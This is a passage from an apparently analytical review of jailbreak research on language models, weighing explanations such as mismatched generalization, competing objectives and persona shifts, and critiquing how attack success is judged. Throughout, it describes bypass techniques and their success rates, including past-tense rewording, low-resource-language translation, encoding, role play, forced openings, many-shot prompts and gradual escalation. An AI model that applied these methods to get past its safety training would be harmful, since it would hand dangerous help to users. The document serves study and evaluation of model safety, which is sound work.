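Yong and colleagues also tried the encoded-text attack on the same 520 requests, and it succeeded on one. In spring 2023, it had worked on about a third of Wei and colleagues' requests to an earlier version of GPT-4. The request sets differ, but a drop this large suggests that OpenAI had acted against the attack, as Yong and colleagues guessed. The hypothesis predicts this drop if OpenAI added refusals of encoded requests to its training data, but if OpenAI added a filter, the drop is no evidence either way.

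Researchers still find the language gap in open models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that make up more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the last group, so they weren't failing to follow instructions in general. Refusals of harmful requests fell much further in Qwen2.5-7B (from 85.6% to 28.8%) than in Gemma-2-9B (from 94.5% to 70.3%).

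In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a larger Qwen model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92% in Tajik. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, also concludes that English safety training doesn't carry over reliably to other languages, although large models kept their safety behaviour better than small ones. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, lists translation among the known failure patterns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), and describes low-resource languages as the place "where safety training is weakest".

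The pattern is less regular for closed models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports tests of 61 configurations of models from five closed families, in ten languages. In 22 of them, more than a third, English was more vulnerable than the low-resource languages, which contradicts the expectation that models refuse less in languages with less data.

Some of the exceptions may be failures to understand. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, wrote disguised harmful requests for ten countries in those countries' main languages, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Among 27 models built for local markets, those with low attack success rates tended to have high rates of irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). Many of the apparently safe models were probably outside A. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in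 *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Their possible explanations included that a model may fail to interpret the jailbreak, or may refuse because the prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, raises a more serious complication. It found that several studies attribute the gap to thin pretraining data, and that extra safety training helps only marginally where pretraining coverage is poor. The two-set picture suggests instead that the model is able enough and lacks only the refusals. Both can be true if a model needs more skill to recognise harm in a language than to produce some sort of answer in it. But then adding refusals in Zulu might achieve little until the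 model has been trained on more Zulu text.

Aziz and colleagues note that when a model answers a harmful request in Zulu, its behaviour doesn't show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. Both failures fit Wei and colleagues' definition of mismatched generalization, and telling them apart requires examining the model's internals.

### The past tense

Refusal can fail on ordinary English as well as on obviously unusual inputs such as encodings and rare languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* by turning harmful requests into questions about what people did in the past. The shoplifting question, for example, would become "How did people use to steal from grocery stores?"

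The researchers used 100 harmful requests from a public test set, covering ten categories of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to 20 past-tense versions of each request, and the attack counted as successful if any version got a harmful answer. GPT-4 was the main judge of the answers. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
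|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

When requests to GPT-4o were rewritten in the past tense, a Llama model judged 65% of them successful and a simple rule counted 73%, both lower than GPT-4's figure. The rule is the least reliable of the three judges, since it also counted 13% of the direct requests to GPT-4o as successes. All three still found a large rise in the success rate on GPT-4o. The rise doesn't depend on having 20 attempts, since GPT-4 judged the first past-tense version alone successful for 57% of the requests.

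The future-tense results matter because the rewordings change more than the tense. Many of the original requests were commands, such as an instruction to write a tutorial, and the new versions were questions. Future-tense questions share that change. On GPT-4o they raised success by 60 points, and the past tense raised it by 87, so much of the effect on that model may come from asking a question about what people do instead of giving an order. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the past tense itself seems to have made most of the difference. (The appendix prints a future-tense instruction that actually asks for the past tense. This is probably a copying error, since the two conditions gave such different results.)

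The attack worked almost every time on most models for requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It was less effective for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed to words that are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. It was also less effective for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. This makes sense because the attack asks how people did something in the past, and a request for a new poem has no historical answer.

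They counted the attack as mismatched generalization because they thought past-tense requests lie too far from the examples used to teach refusal. Some of their own results don't fit this explanation well. OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and summaries of that reasoning sometimes mentioned that a past-tense request might be harmful before the model answered it as history. In those cases, the model had not overlooked the harm. OpenAI had also put a separate filter in front of these models, and it blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Perhaps the filter's training had the same gap, or perhaps both systems treated questions about the past as more acceptable.

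### Adding the missing examples

Unlike most black-box researchers, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also changed the model's training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, then tested it on the other 50 requests. They also measured overrefusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

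| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Past-tense attack success | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the added data, the attack stopped working entirely, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. Every mixture contained the same 394 refusals and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations, from roughly 19,000 in the 2% mixture to 900 in the 30% mixture. The rate of overrefusal therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary data accompanies the refusals, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off. They thought the 2% mixture already compared well with Llama-3 8B, which had a similar attack success rate (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests.

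The researchers identified a gap in the training data, filled it, and saw the failure disappear on requests that weren't in the new data. This tested both the proposed cause and the fix, which an outsider can rarely do with a closed model.

The gap may not have been the cause. Training a model to refuse a kind of request usually makes it refuse that kind more often, whatever made it comply before. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered because it treated historical questions as harmless, the same 394 refusals would have taught it to refuse them. The rise in overrefusal also suggests that the added training did more than fill in a missing tense. The experiment lacks a control group trained on the same number of refusals of direct, present-tense requests. If those had cut the past-tense success rate just as far, the absence of past-tense examples couldn't have been the problem. The overrefusal test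 is also limited because it matched harmless requests by topic and didn't target innocent questions about history, which the model seems most likely to refuse wrongly after this training.

### Is the explanation circular?

One objection is that the definition of S makes this explanation circular. S contains the inputs on which safety training holds, so any successful jailbreak is outside S by definition. Saying that a jailbreak worked because its input was outside S only restates that the model failed to refuse. If a researcher's only evidence that an input lies beyond safety training is that the model answered it, the hypothesis can explain any jailbreak after the fact but can't predict which ones will work.

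Researchers can make this explanation testable by replacing "where safety training holds" with something they can establish before running the attack, such as how far an input is from the examples used in safety training. They could then test whether models tend to answer inputs that are far from the refusal examples. The difficulty is defining "far" without looking at the results.

The objection is weaker for encoded text. Wei and colleagues had reason to expect a gap there whatever the outcome, because hardly anyone would think of writing safety examples in that form. There was no comparable reason for the past tense. People ask questions in the past tense all the time, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion presented their result as a surprise. They concluded that past-tense requests were far from the refusal examples after seeing that the attack succeeded and the repair worked.

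They also pointed out that refusal learned in English failed to carry over to requests in the past tense, even though earlier studies had found that it carries over to other languages. It carries over poorly to Zulu and Tajik, but it does carry over to Italian. GPT-4 refused 99% of the Italian translations in Yong and colleagues' study, while GPT-4o answered most of the past-tense requests at the first attempt. The models and requests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

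An Italian translation shares almost no words with the original English request, so any measure based on wording places it much further from the request than a past-tense version. This ranks the two in the wrong order. Measuring how unusual a text looks has the same problem. An outsider could use an open model to calculate how probable each rewording is as ordinary text, but past-tense questions would surely look normal.

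Distance in meaning explains the results better, because the Italian version asks for the same thing while the past-tense version asks about history. But if that is why the past tense works, the model may be drawing a distinction that its developer partly intended, and it's no longer clear that safety training failed to generalize. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that a model represents the same request similarly across languages but differently across tenses. The similarity between these representations would be an independent measure if someone computed it before the attack, though this requires access to the model's internals.

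Common Crawl share is the best measure outsiders have used so far. It is public, nobody chose it by looking at which attacks worked, and it sorted languages by refusal rate quite well in Aziz and colleagues' study. However, it measures how much text is available for pretraining, and they used it because developers rarely disclose their pretraining data. It is evidence about S only if safety data is scarce in the same languages as web text, which is likely but unverified. A low share should shrink both A and S, so the share alone can't show which of them changed. It is also useless for comparisons within a single language, since past-tense English, for example, has no Common Crawl share of its own.

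A researcher with access to the refusal dataset could count the past-tense or Zulu examples and check whether the count predicted refusal. If the dataset isn't available, they can train an open model to refuse, using a dataset of their own that leaves out chosen kinds of request. They could then vary the number of past-tense refusals from none to many, keeping the total number of refusals fixed, so that they control what falls outside safety training instead of inferring it. If the hypothesis is right, past-tense attacks should succeed less often as the number of past-tense refusals rises. The researcher would also ask harmless past-tense questions at each stage to check whether the model could still answer them.

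## Whether the two failure modes are distinct, and which other accounts compete with them

A developer could in principle fix mismatched generalization without fixing competing objectives, or the reverse, because the first concerns the examples in safety training and the second concerns what training rewards.

Real training has limited examples and several goals, so one jailbreak can exploit both weaknesses. For instance, a user could write a prompt in Zulu and demand that the response open agreeably. This overlap doesn't count against the hypotheses, since a failure can have two causes. The bigger problem is that either hypothesis can often explain the same technique equally well.

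The two hypotheses also don't cover every case. A model might refuse a request but answer it when a word is misspelled, even though the typo doesn't appeal to a competing goal and safety training included plenty of typos. A model might also answer a question because its developer wants it to help most of the people who ask that question.

### Jailbreaks that fit both hypotheses

Wei and colleagues classified role play as a case of competing objectives. The popular prompts give detailed instructions for playing a character, which engages the instruction-following objective, and some require each reply to start with the character's name, which engages the pretraining objective. Their best role-play prompt worked more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% of the curated requests) than on GPT-4, but it never worked on Claude v1.3, probably because of Claude's safety training. If Anthropic fixed the problem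 by adding examples of refused role play, the original failure looks like a gap in coverage. But new examples can also teach the reward model to score refusals higher during role play, which is one way to resolve a conflict between objectives. A developer could distinguish these explanations by adding role-play prompts to training without changing the reward model; if the model then refused, the problem was coverage.

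Style instructions are just as hard to assign to one failure mode. Wei and colleagues classify a ban on long words as competing objectives and a request for output in a computer data format as mismatched generalization. Yet both are harmless instructions about form that make an ordinary refusal awkward, and in their experiments they label both "style injection".

Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks that force the opening of a model's answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) puts them under mismatched generalization, while Wei and colleagues used a required opening as their first example of competing objectives. In Wei and colleagues' example, the user asks for the opening. In the taxonomy's version, the attacker writes it directly into the model's reply, so there is no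 instruction to obey. But both attacks rely on the model's tendency to continue a reply that has begun by agreeing.

Another attack fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. Peláez-González and colleagues treat this attack as a case of competing objectives. But safety training probably includes few prompts of this length and kind, which would make the attack a case of mismatched generalization.

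In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless topics and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, cite a success rate above 70% for one such method and point out that each message looks harmless by itself. Competing objectives could explain why the method works, because after several helpful replies another helpful reply is the natural continuation. So could mismatched generalization, if safety training consists mostly of single requests. And if every message really is harmless, there may be no message that the model should have refused. Wei and colleagues left multi-turn attacks as an open question.

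### What combined attacks show

Wei and colleagues built one of their strongest attacks from three simpler ones: an agreeable opening, rules against refusal phrases, and encoded text. Two of these come from competing objectives and one from mismatched generalization. If the hypotheses describe separate causes, one might expect the techniques to work independently, and this is easy to calculate. For GPT-4, the probability that at least one of three independent techniques succeeds is

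1 − (25/32 × 24/32 × 21/32) = 61.5%

where each fraction is the share of the 32 requests on which a technique failed.

| | GPT-4, of 32 | Claude v1.3, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | 7 (22%) | 0 |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 8 (25%) | 5 (16%) |
| Encoded request and reply | 11 (34%) | 12 (38%) |
| At least one, if independent | 19.7 (61.5%) | 15.1 (47%) |
| At least one, if they never overlap | 26 (81%) | 17 (53%) |
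| All three in one prompt | 18 (56%) | 21 (66%) |

GPT-4's result is close to the figure for independence, but this is weak evidence about causes. Independence here means only that one technique's success on a request doesn't predict whether another would succeed on it. Techniques with different causes would still tend to succeed on the same requests if some requests are easier to get answered than others, and techniques that share a cause might succeed on different requests. The combined attack is also a new prompt rather than three separate attempts, and its parts can interfere with one another. Three of GPT-4's responses to it were unclear.

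Claude's result is more informative. Used separately, the techniques could have succeeded on at most 17 different requests, and only if their successes never overlapped. The combination succeeded on 21, so at least four requests worked only when the techniques were combined. Wei and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the replies, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

This shows that the techniques reinforce one another, but a single shared cause would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's odds of complying are 1 to 20, and each of two techniques multiplies them by six. Either technique alone raises the odds to 6 to 20, or a 23% chance of compliance. Together they raise the odds to 36 to 20, or 64%, while the formula for independent techniques gives 41%. The calculation is the same whether the techniques exploit one weakness or two.

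To learn more, researchers would need results on each request for every pair of techniques and for all three combined. They would also need to fix one supposed cause in training and see whether the other techniques still worked.

Shida and colleagues more recently tested combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their attack had three elements: a comparison of harmful and harmless answers framed as teaching material, an expert role, and a request that the model rate its own answer. The comparison alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three elements together succeeded 71.4% of the time. They concluded that the model had learned to resist each element but not the combination, and that this supported mismatched generalization.

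Those percentages are one and five out of seven categories of harm. The researchers prepared ten prompts for each category, but they counted only the categories in which an attack succeeded and gave no rate for individual prompts. With so few categories, a gap this large would arise at least 12% of the time even if the two versions were equally effective. The expert role also added nothing measurable, because the other two elements succeeded in five categories without it. Shida and colleagues didn't report results for the expert role or the self-rating alone, so nobody can compare the combination's result with the one expected if the elements worked independently.

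Their own account of the attack is that several demanding tasks leave the model too little capacity to judge safety, which differs from mismatched generalization. If the model is overloaded, the attack might still work after safety training on the same combinations of tasks, but if the model only lacks examples, that training should stop it. A control with an equally demanding but irrelevant task would have helped to separate these explanations. The comparison element also uses educational framing, which the paper gives as a typical case of competing objectives. At least three explanations therefore fit the attack, and its success is not evidence for one over the others.

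### Robustness as a third category

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, a lack of adversarial robustness, to the original two. They assume that a network can learn very specific rules that fit accidental patterns in its training data, so a small change to the input that people would consider irrelevant may change the output. Typical attacks append a string of meaningless characters, introduce typos or paraphrase the request.

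There is a good case for a category like this, because a meaningless string gives the model no new goal and isn't a language or format that the model has learned to use. But the taxonomy doesn't separate it cleanly from mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues say that safety training may have too few examples in the unreliable regions, and that mismatched generalization covers regions that safety training leaves out. This is a difference of degree, and an outsider who can't see the refusal dataset can't tell few examples from none. Wei and colleagues classify replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as mismatched generalization, while the taxonomy classifies it as a robustness attack.

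The regularity of the failures might distinguish the two modes better. If refusal fails across a whole language, a gap in coverage is a plausible cause. If it fails for one arrangement of words and returns when the user moves a comma, the model probably has a brittle rule. Outsiders could test this by making many small, random changes to the same request. The taxonomy reports no such test. It sorts published attacks by judgement and places ten of the text-only methods, including Wei and colleagues' own, in a "mixed" group.

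### Two proofs that jailbreaks will remain

Su and colleagues took a statistical approach, splitting a prompt into a concept, such as shoplifting, and a query, which is how the user asks about it. An attacker changes the query and keeps the concept. In their proof, they assume that safety training leaves harmful responses possible, and that an attacker can shift the model's output probabilities by up to a distance ε by rewording the query. They count a model as jailbroken if the total probability of a harmful response reaches a small threshold p. At p = 1%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts to get one harmful answer.

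Under these assumptions, the probability that the attacker finds a jailbreak is at least

1 − γ · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Here n is the number of possible responses, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and a grows with the number of harmful responses. The probability is taken over the models that training might have produced. The crucial quantity, γ, measures how densely those models are concentrated in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with an even spread over all possible outputs.

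In a hypothetical case with 10,001 possible responses, half of them harmful, and a threshold of 1%, a is in the hundreds and the part in square brackets is almost zero. A jailbreak is then almost certain unless γ is enormous. Successful safety training might well make γ that large, because a model that nearly always gives one of a few refusals occupies a tiny part of the space of possible outputs. If training reliably produces such models, the formula's value can fall to zero or below, in which case it provides no guarantee.

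Su and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a harmful request has many more harmful answers than developers can write safe ones. However, the number of answers doesn't determine their total probability, since a single stock refusal could have 99.99% of it. They call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but that holds only if training doesn't concentrate probability this heavily and attackers have the reach the theorem assumes. They did not measure that reach. They also acknowledge that their framework may not account for multi-turn conversations.

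Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved a related result. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. A sentence that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ makes P₋ count for more in what follows. Suppose that each sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of its odds by more than β on average. Then there is a prompt that makes the model behave about as badly as P₋, to within a margin ε, and its length in sentences is

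(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences when α is one in a million and 6.3 when α is one in a trillion, so making the behaviour a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, and its behaviour deteriorated after roughly the predicted three sentences. They could not extract a real P₋, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used that instead. They tested traits such as disagreeableness rather than compliance with harmful requests. The proof also requires P₋ to keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and a model that can start badly and then recover may have no such component.

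The prompts in the proof are samples of bad behaviour, so the theorem fits the attack with many examples much better than it fits encoding or translation. The theorem is also relevant to gradual escalation, because each well-behaved reply in a conversation shifts weight back to P₊, and the attacker then needs more text to be sure of success. Escalation may avoid this shift by never provoking a refusal.

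Both proofs are compatible with the two hypotheses. They explain why some prompt might still elicit a rare harmful answer, but they don't help predict whether writing the request in Zulu or in the past tense will do so.

### A change of persona

In a more intuitive version of Wolf and colleagues' mixture, the components are characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, refusing is a habit of the Assistant, and a prompt can avoid it by getting the model to play a different character. This explanation requires neither a conflict between goals nor an unfamiliar kind of input.

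Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this on three open models. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 roles and while it answered normally, and used the average difference to measure how close it was to its usual Assistant character. They then tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigned a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful responses to 65% to 89% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question.

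When the researchers pushed the activations towards the Assistant, harmful responses became less common. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. In two of the models, preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause while keeping the prompts the same.

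Still, a substantial share of the harmful responses remained, even though these attacks were designed to change the persona, which is where the account should do best. Distance from the Assistant also predicted harm only moderately well. In one experiment, a model played a role in the first turn and received a harmful question in the second. Its distance after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

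Lu and colleagues also studied longer conversations. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved it away from the Assistant even without a jailbreak. The model's position depended mainly on the latest message rather than on its earlier position. This weakens the idea that gradual escalation works because drift builds up over time, although the latest message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

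The persona account competes most directly with Wei and colleagues' account of role play, and existing experiments don't show which is right. A model told to play a criminal is both following an instruction and changing character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that many of the characters a model can play may have no stable profile that anyone could recognise again. For those characters, "change of persona" may be little more than another name for role play. It would be useful to test whether the harmful answers continue after the role-play instruction is withdrawn. The persona account also explains little about encoded or translated requests, which don't ask the model to be anyone else.

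### Requests with an unclear purpose

A shop owner and a shoplifter can both ask how people steal from grocery stores. If they use the same words, no amount of training will let a model tell them apart from the text alone. On this view, some apparent jailbreaks succeed because the new wording is what a legitimate user might write, and the developer wants the model to help such users. This contradicts Su and colleagues' assumption that the concept alone determines whether a request is harmful.

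*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing attacks on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests. A second copy of each model rated how likely each prompt was to be seeking harmful output and blocked the suspicious ones. Prompts that disguised the request as computer code got harmful answers 61% of the time, but the filter let through only 2% of these prompts. Past-tense questions got harmful answers 57% of the time, and the filter let through 75% of them.

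Ambiguity doesn't explain well why the code disguise works, since the same models usually rated the prompt as suspicious when asked. The researchers didn't measure how often the filter blocked harmless prompts, however, so the models may have been reacting to the prompt's strangeness. Ambiguity explains the past tense much better, because the models often took past-tense requests for ordinary curiosity about history. Xu and colleagues caution that their results don't establish why the attacks work. They also surveyed people about everyday requests that could be put to harmful use. Respondents disagreed about which ones a model should answer, and many wanted some answered despite the risk.

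In a small test in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a prewritten opening got a model to answer requests even though the model's activations for those requests fell on the harmful side. Uncertainty about the user's purpose can't easily explain this result.

An unclear purpose also doesn't justify a full answer. A model that can't tell the shop owner from the shoplifter can still explain how stores prevent theft without giving instructions for stealing. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examines requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and sorts responses into refusals, general answers, answers to a safer version of the task, and direct answers. Direct answers were often unsafe. Models also looked less safe when the researchers scored related prompts with different purposes as a set instead of averaging over single prompts, so part of the problem is that models treat intent inconsistently.

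## What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report jailbreak results as an attack success rate, and "success" can mean at least three things: the model does not refuse, its answer is on topic, or its answer is correct enough to be useful. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates. One reason they gave is that some studies count any response without an explicit refusal, while others require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose.

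Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are hypotheses about why a model doesn't refuse. They don't predict whether the answer will be useful, which depends on the model's knowledge and on how much the jailbreak impairs its ability to answer. Someone who asks the shoplifting question in a language the model handles poorly may get neither a refusal nor usable advice.

The choice of measure can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, researchers try three attacks on the same 100 questions, 90 of which the model would answer correctly if it had never learned to refuse.

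| Attack | Not refused | On topic | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the question | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Role play | 60 | 55 | 35 |
| A long prompt full of examples | 30 | 29 | 26 |

Rewriting bypasses the most refusals but produces the fewest correct answers. Someone could fully explain why it bypasses refusals without knowing how few correct answers it produces.

### How judges err

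The simplest judge searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that judges like this had led researchers to exaggerate how well jailbreaks work. One of their examples was the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues reported for requests in Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, GPT-4's responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

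Yong and colleagues labelled GPT-4's responses by hand, so human judges don't solve the problem if they only check whether a response looks harmful and on topic. GPT-4 may still have often failed to refuse requests in Scots Gaelic, but it probably understood fewer of them than the labels suggest, which weakens this result as an example of mismatched generalization.

StrongREJECT, the replacement that Souly and colleagues built, uses a language model as the judge. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

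score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero, and so does a response that avoids refusing but is neither specific nor convincing.

To test this, five hired labellers rated 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The phrase search was even worse for comparing attacks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less effective attacks higher. StrongREJECT's ranking correlated at 0.85.

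However, a fluent, convincing set of instructions with one fatal mistake could get full marks from a language model, and probably from a hired labeller too. StrongREJECT is a good measure of whether an answer is on topic and detailed, but only a rough guide to whether it would work.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a real case of the reversal in the invented example. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. Translation into the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues had used had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when they searched the responses for refusal phrases. It had the lowest, 2.7%, when another language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. For one of the models, the researchers read the final response to each request and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back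 into English.

These models are much weaker than GPT-4, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check their StrongREJECT-style judge against human labels, so 2.7% may be too low. But the 31 translations, which are neither refusals nor harmful answers, are enough to show that the phrase search was badly wrong. A researcher who counted them as successes would conclude that safety training fails in these languages, when the models had mostly misunderstood the task.

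Judges differ in which attacks they count as successful, as well as in how strict they are. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, a classifier trained on human preferences found no successes in 150 cases, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found 56. For translation, the classifier found 94 successes and the StrongREJECT-style judge found four. Judges also disagreed about the past-tense attack, though all of them found a large effect. Without human labels for the individual responses, we can't tell which judge was right about the fiction attack.

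*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several judges on two collections of responses. The best judges either assessed refusal separately from quality, as StrongREJECT does, or broke the harmful request into smaller criteria and scored each. These methods all worked less well on the collection that left out refusals. A judge can achieve high overall accuracy by recognising obvious refusals and still be unreliable on the responses that determine whether an attack worked.

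### Failures that the attack didn't cause

A success rate also includes responses that the model would have given without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, with the usual randomness in its replies. The phrase search found at least one success for every request. The StrongREJECT-style judge found one for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the responses informally, found one for about 42%. An attack that makes 100 attempts at each request should therefore be compared with 100 attempts at the unaltered request rather than one.

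Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance that it miscounts at least one of 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attack that makes many attempts will look effective partly because of these errors.

Maple and colleagues dealt with the first problem by testing every request with and without an attack. Their benchmark, run for MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared tests for AI systems, covers 264 requests in 11 categories of harm, eight open models and 11 attacks. Overall, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

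Two of the categories show why the baseline is necessary. The models gave unsafe responses to 1.56% of requests about violent crime without an attack and 16.67% under attack. For requests for sexual content, the rates were 20.31% and 17.67%. The rates under attack are similar, but the attacks accounted for nearly all the failures on violent crime and made the models slightly safer on sexual content. A theory of jailbreaks therefore has to explain the failures on violent crime, but not those on sexual content, which were at least as common without a jailbreak.

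The gap is a net figure, though. If an attack gets ten new requests answered but makes the model refuse ten others it used to answer, the gap is zero. Results for each request would separate the two effects, but Maple and colleagues published only the overall rates. They also picked requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in a preliminary test, so the baseline doesn't estimate how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

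Their judge treats refusal as an intermediate step. It gives each response one score from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and another for how much practical help it provides. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the response unsafe. This handles mixed responses well, since a model that condemns shoplifting and then explains how to do it still gets a 2 for practical help. But a model that complies as though the request were routine gets a 2 for acceptance even if its instructions are useless, so the resulting rate still doesn't measure how often answers are correct.

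Some attacks ask for the answer in code or another disguised form, and a judge that can't read it may wrongly record it as safe. The MLCommons judge first looks for and decodes such disguises, then scores the meaning a user could extract. Maple and colleagues left one attack out of the results after finding a limitation in the judge. They still list answers the judge couldn't read among the possible reasons some models seemed safer under attack.

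Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. At these rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe, but the reported figure under attack was 18.65%. The labelled responses, which came from attacks, were probably harder to judge than the typical response in the benchmark, so these error rates can't be used to correct the headline figures.

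Subtracting the baseline removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common with and without an attack. Maple and colleagues think responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so some of the 7.57 points could come from extra false alarms. The human labels also have weaknesses. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, but only one person labelled the remaining 819.

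### The jailbreak tax

None of these judges can reliably tell whether harmful instructions are correct. Checking them takes expertise, and trying them out could cause harm. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about maths or biology, and trained others to refuse them. They then used jailbreaks to get around the refusals and marked the answers.

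For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the safety training it already had. They reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, without changing the arithmetic, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, to test whether the odd subject matter alone made the maths harder.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

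tax = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse or, for Claude, its accuracy on the unicorn problems. U is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it didn't refuse. In the invented example, U₀ is 90%. The rewriting attack got 10 correct answers out of 90 responses, so U is 11% and the tax is 88%. The tax is 35% for role play and 4% for the prompt full of examples. Role play still produced more correct answers than the examples, 35 against 26, because it got past refusal twice as often. Measuring how much useful help an attack provides therefore requires both the tax and the success rate.

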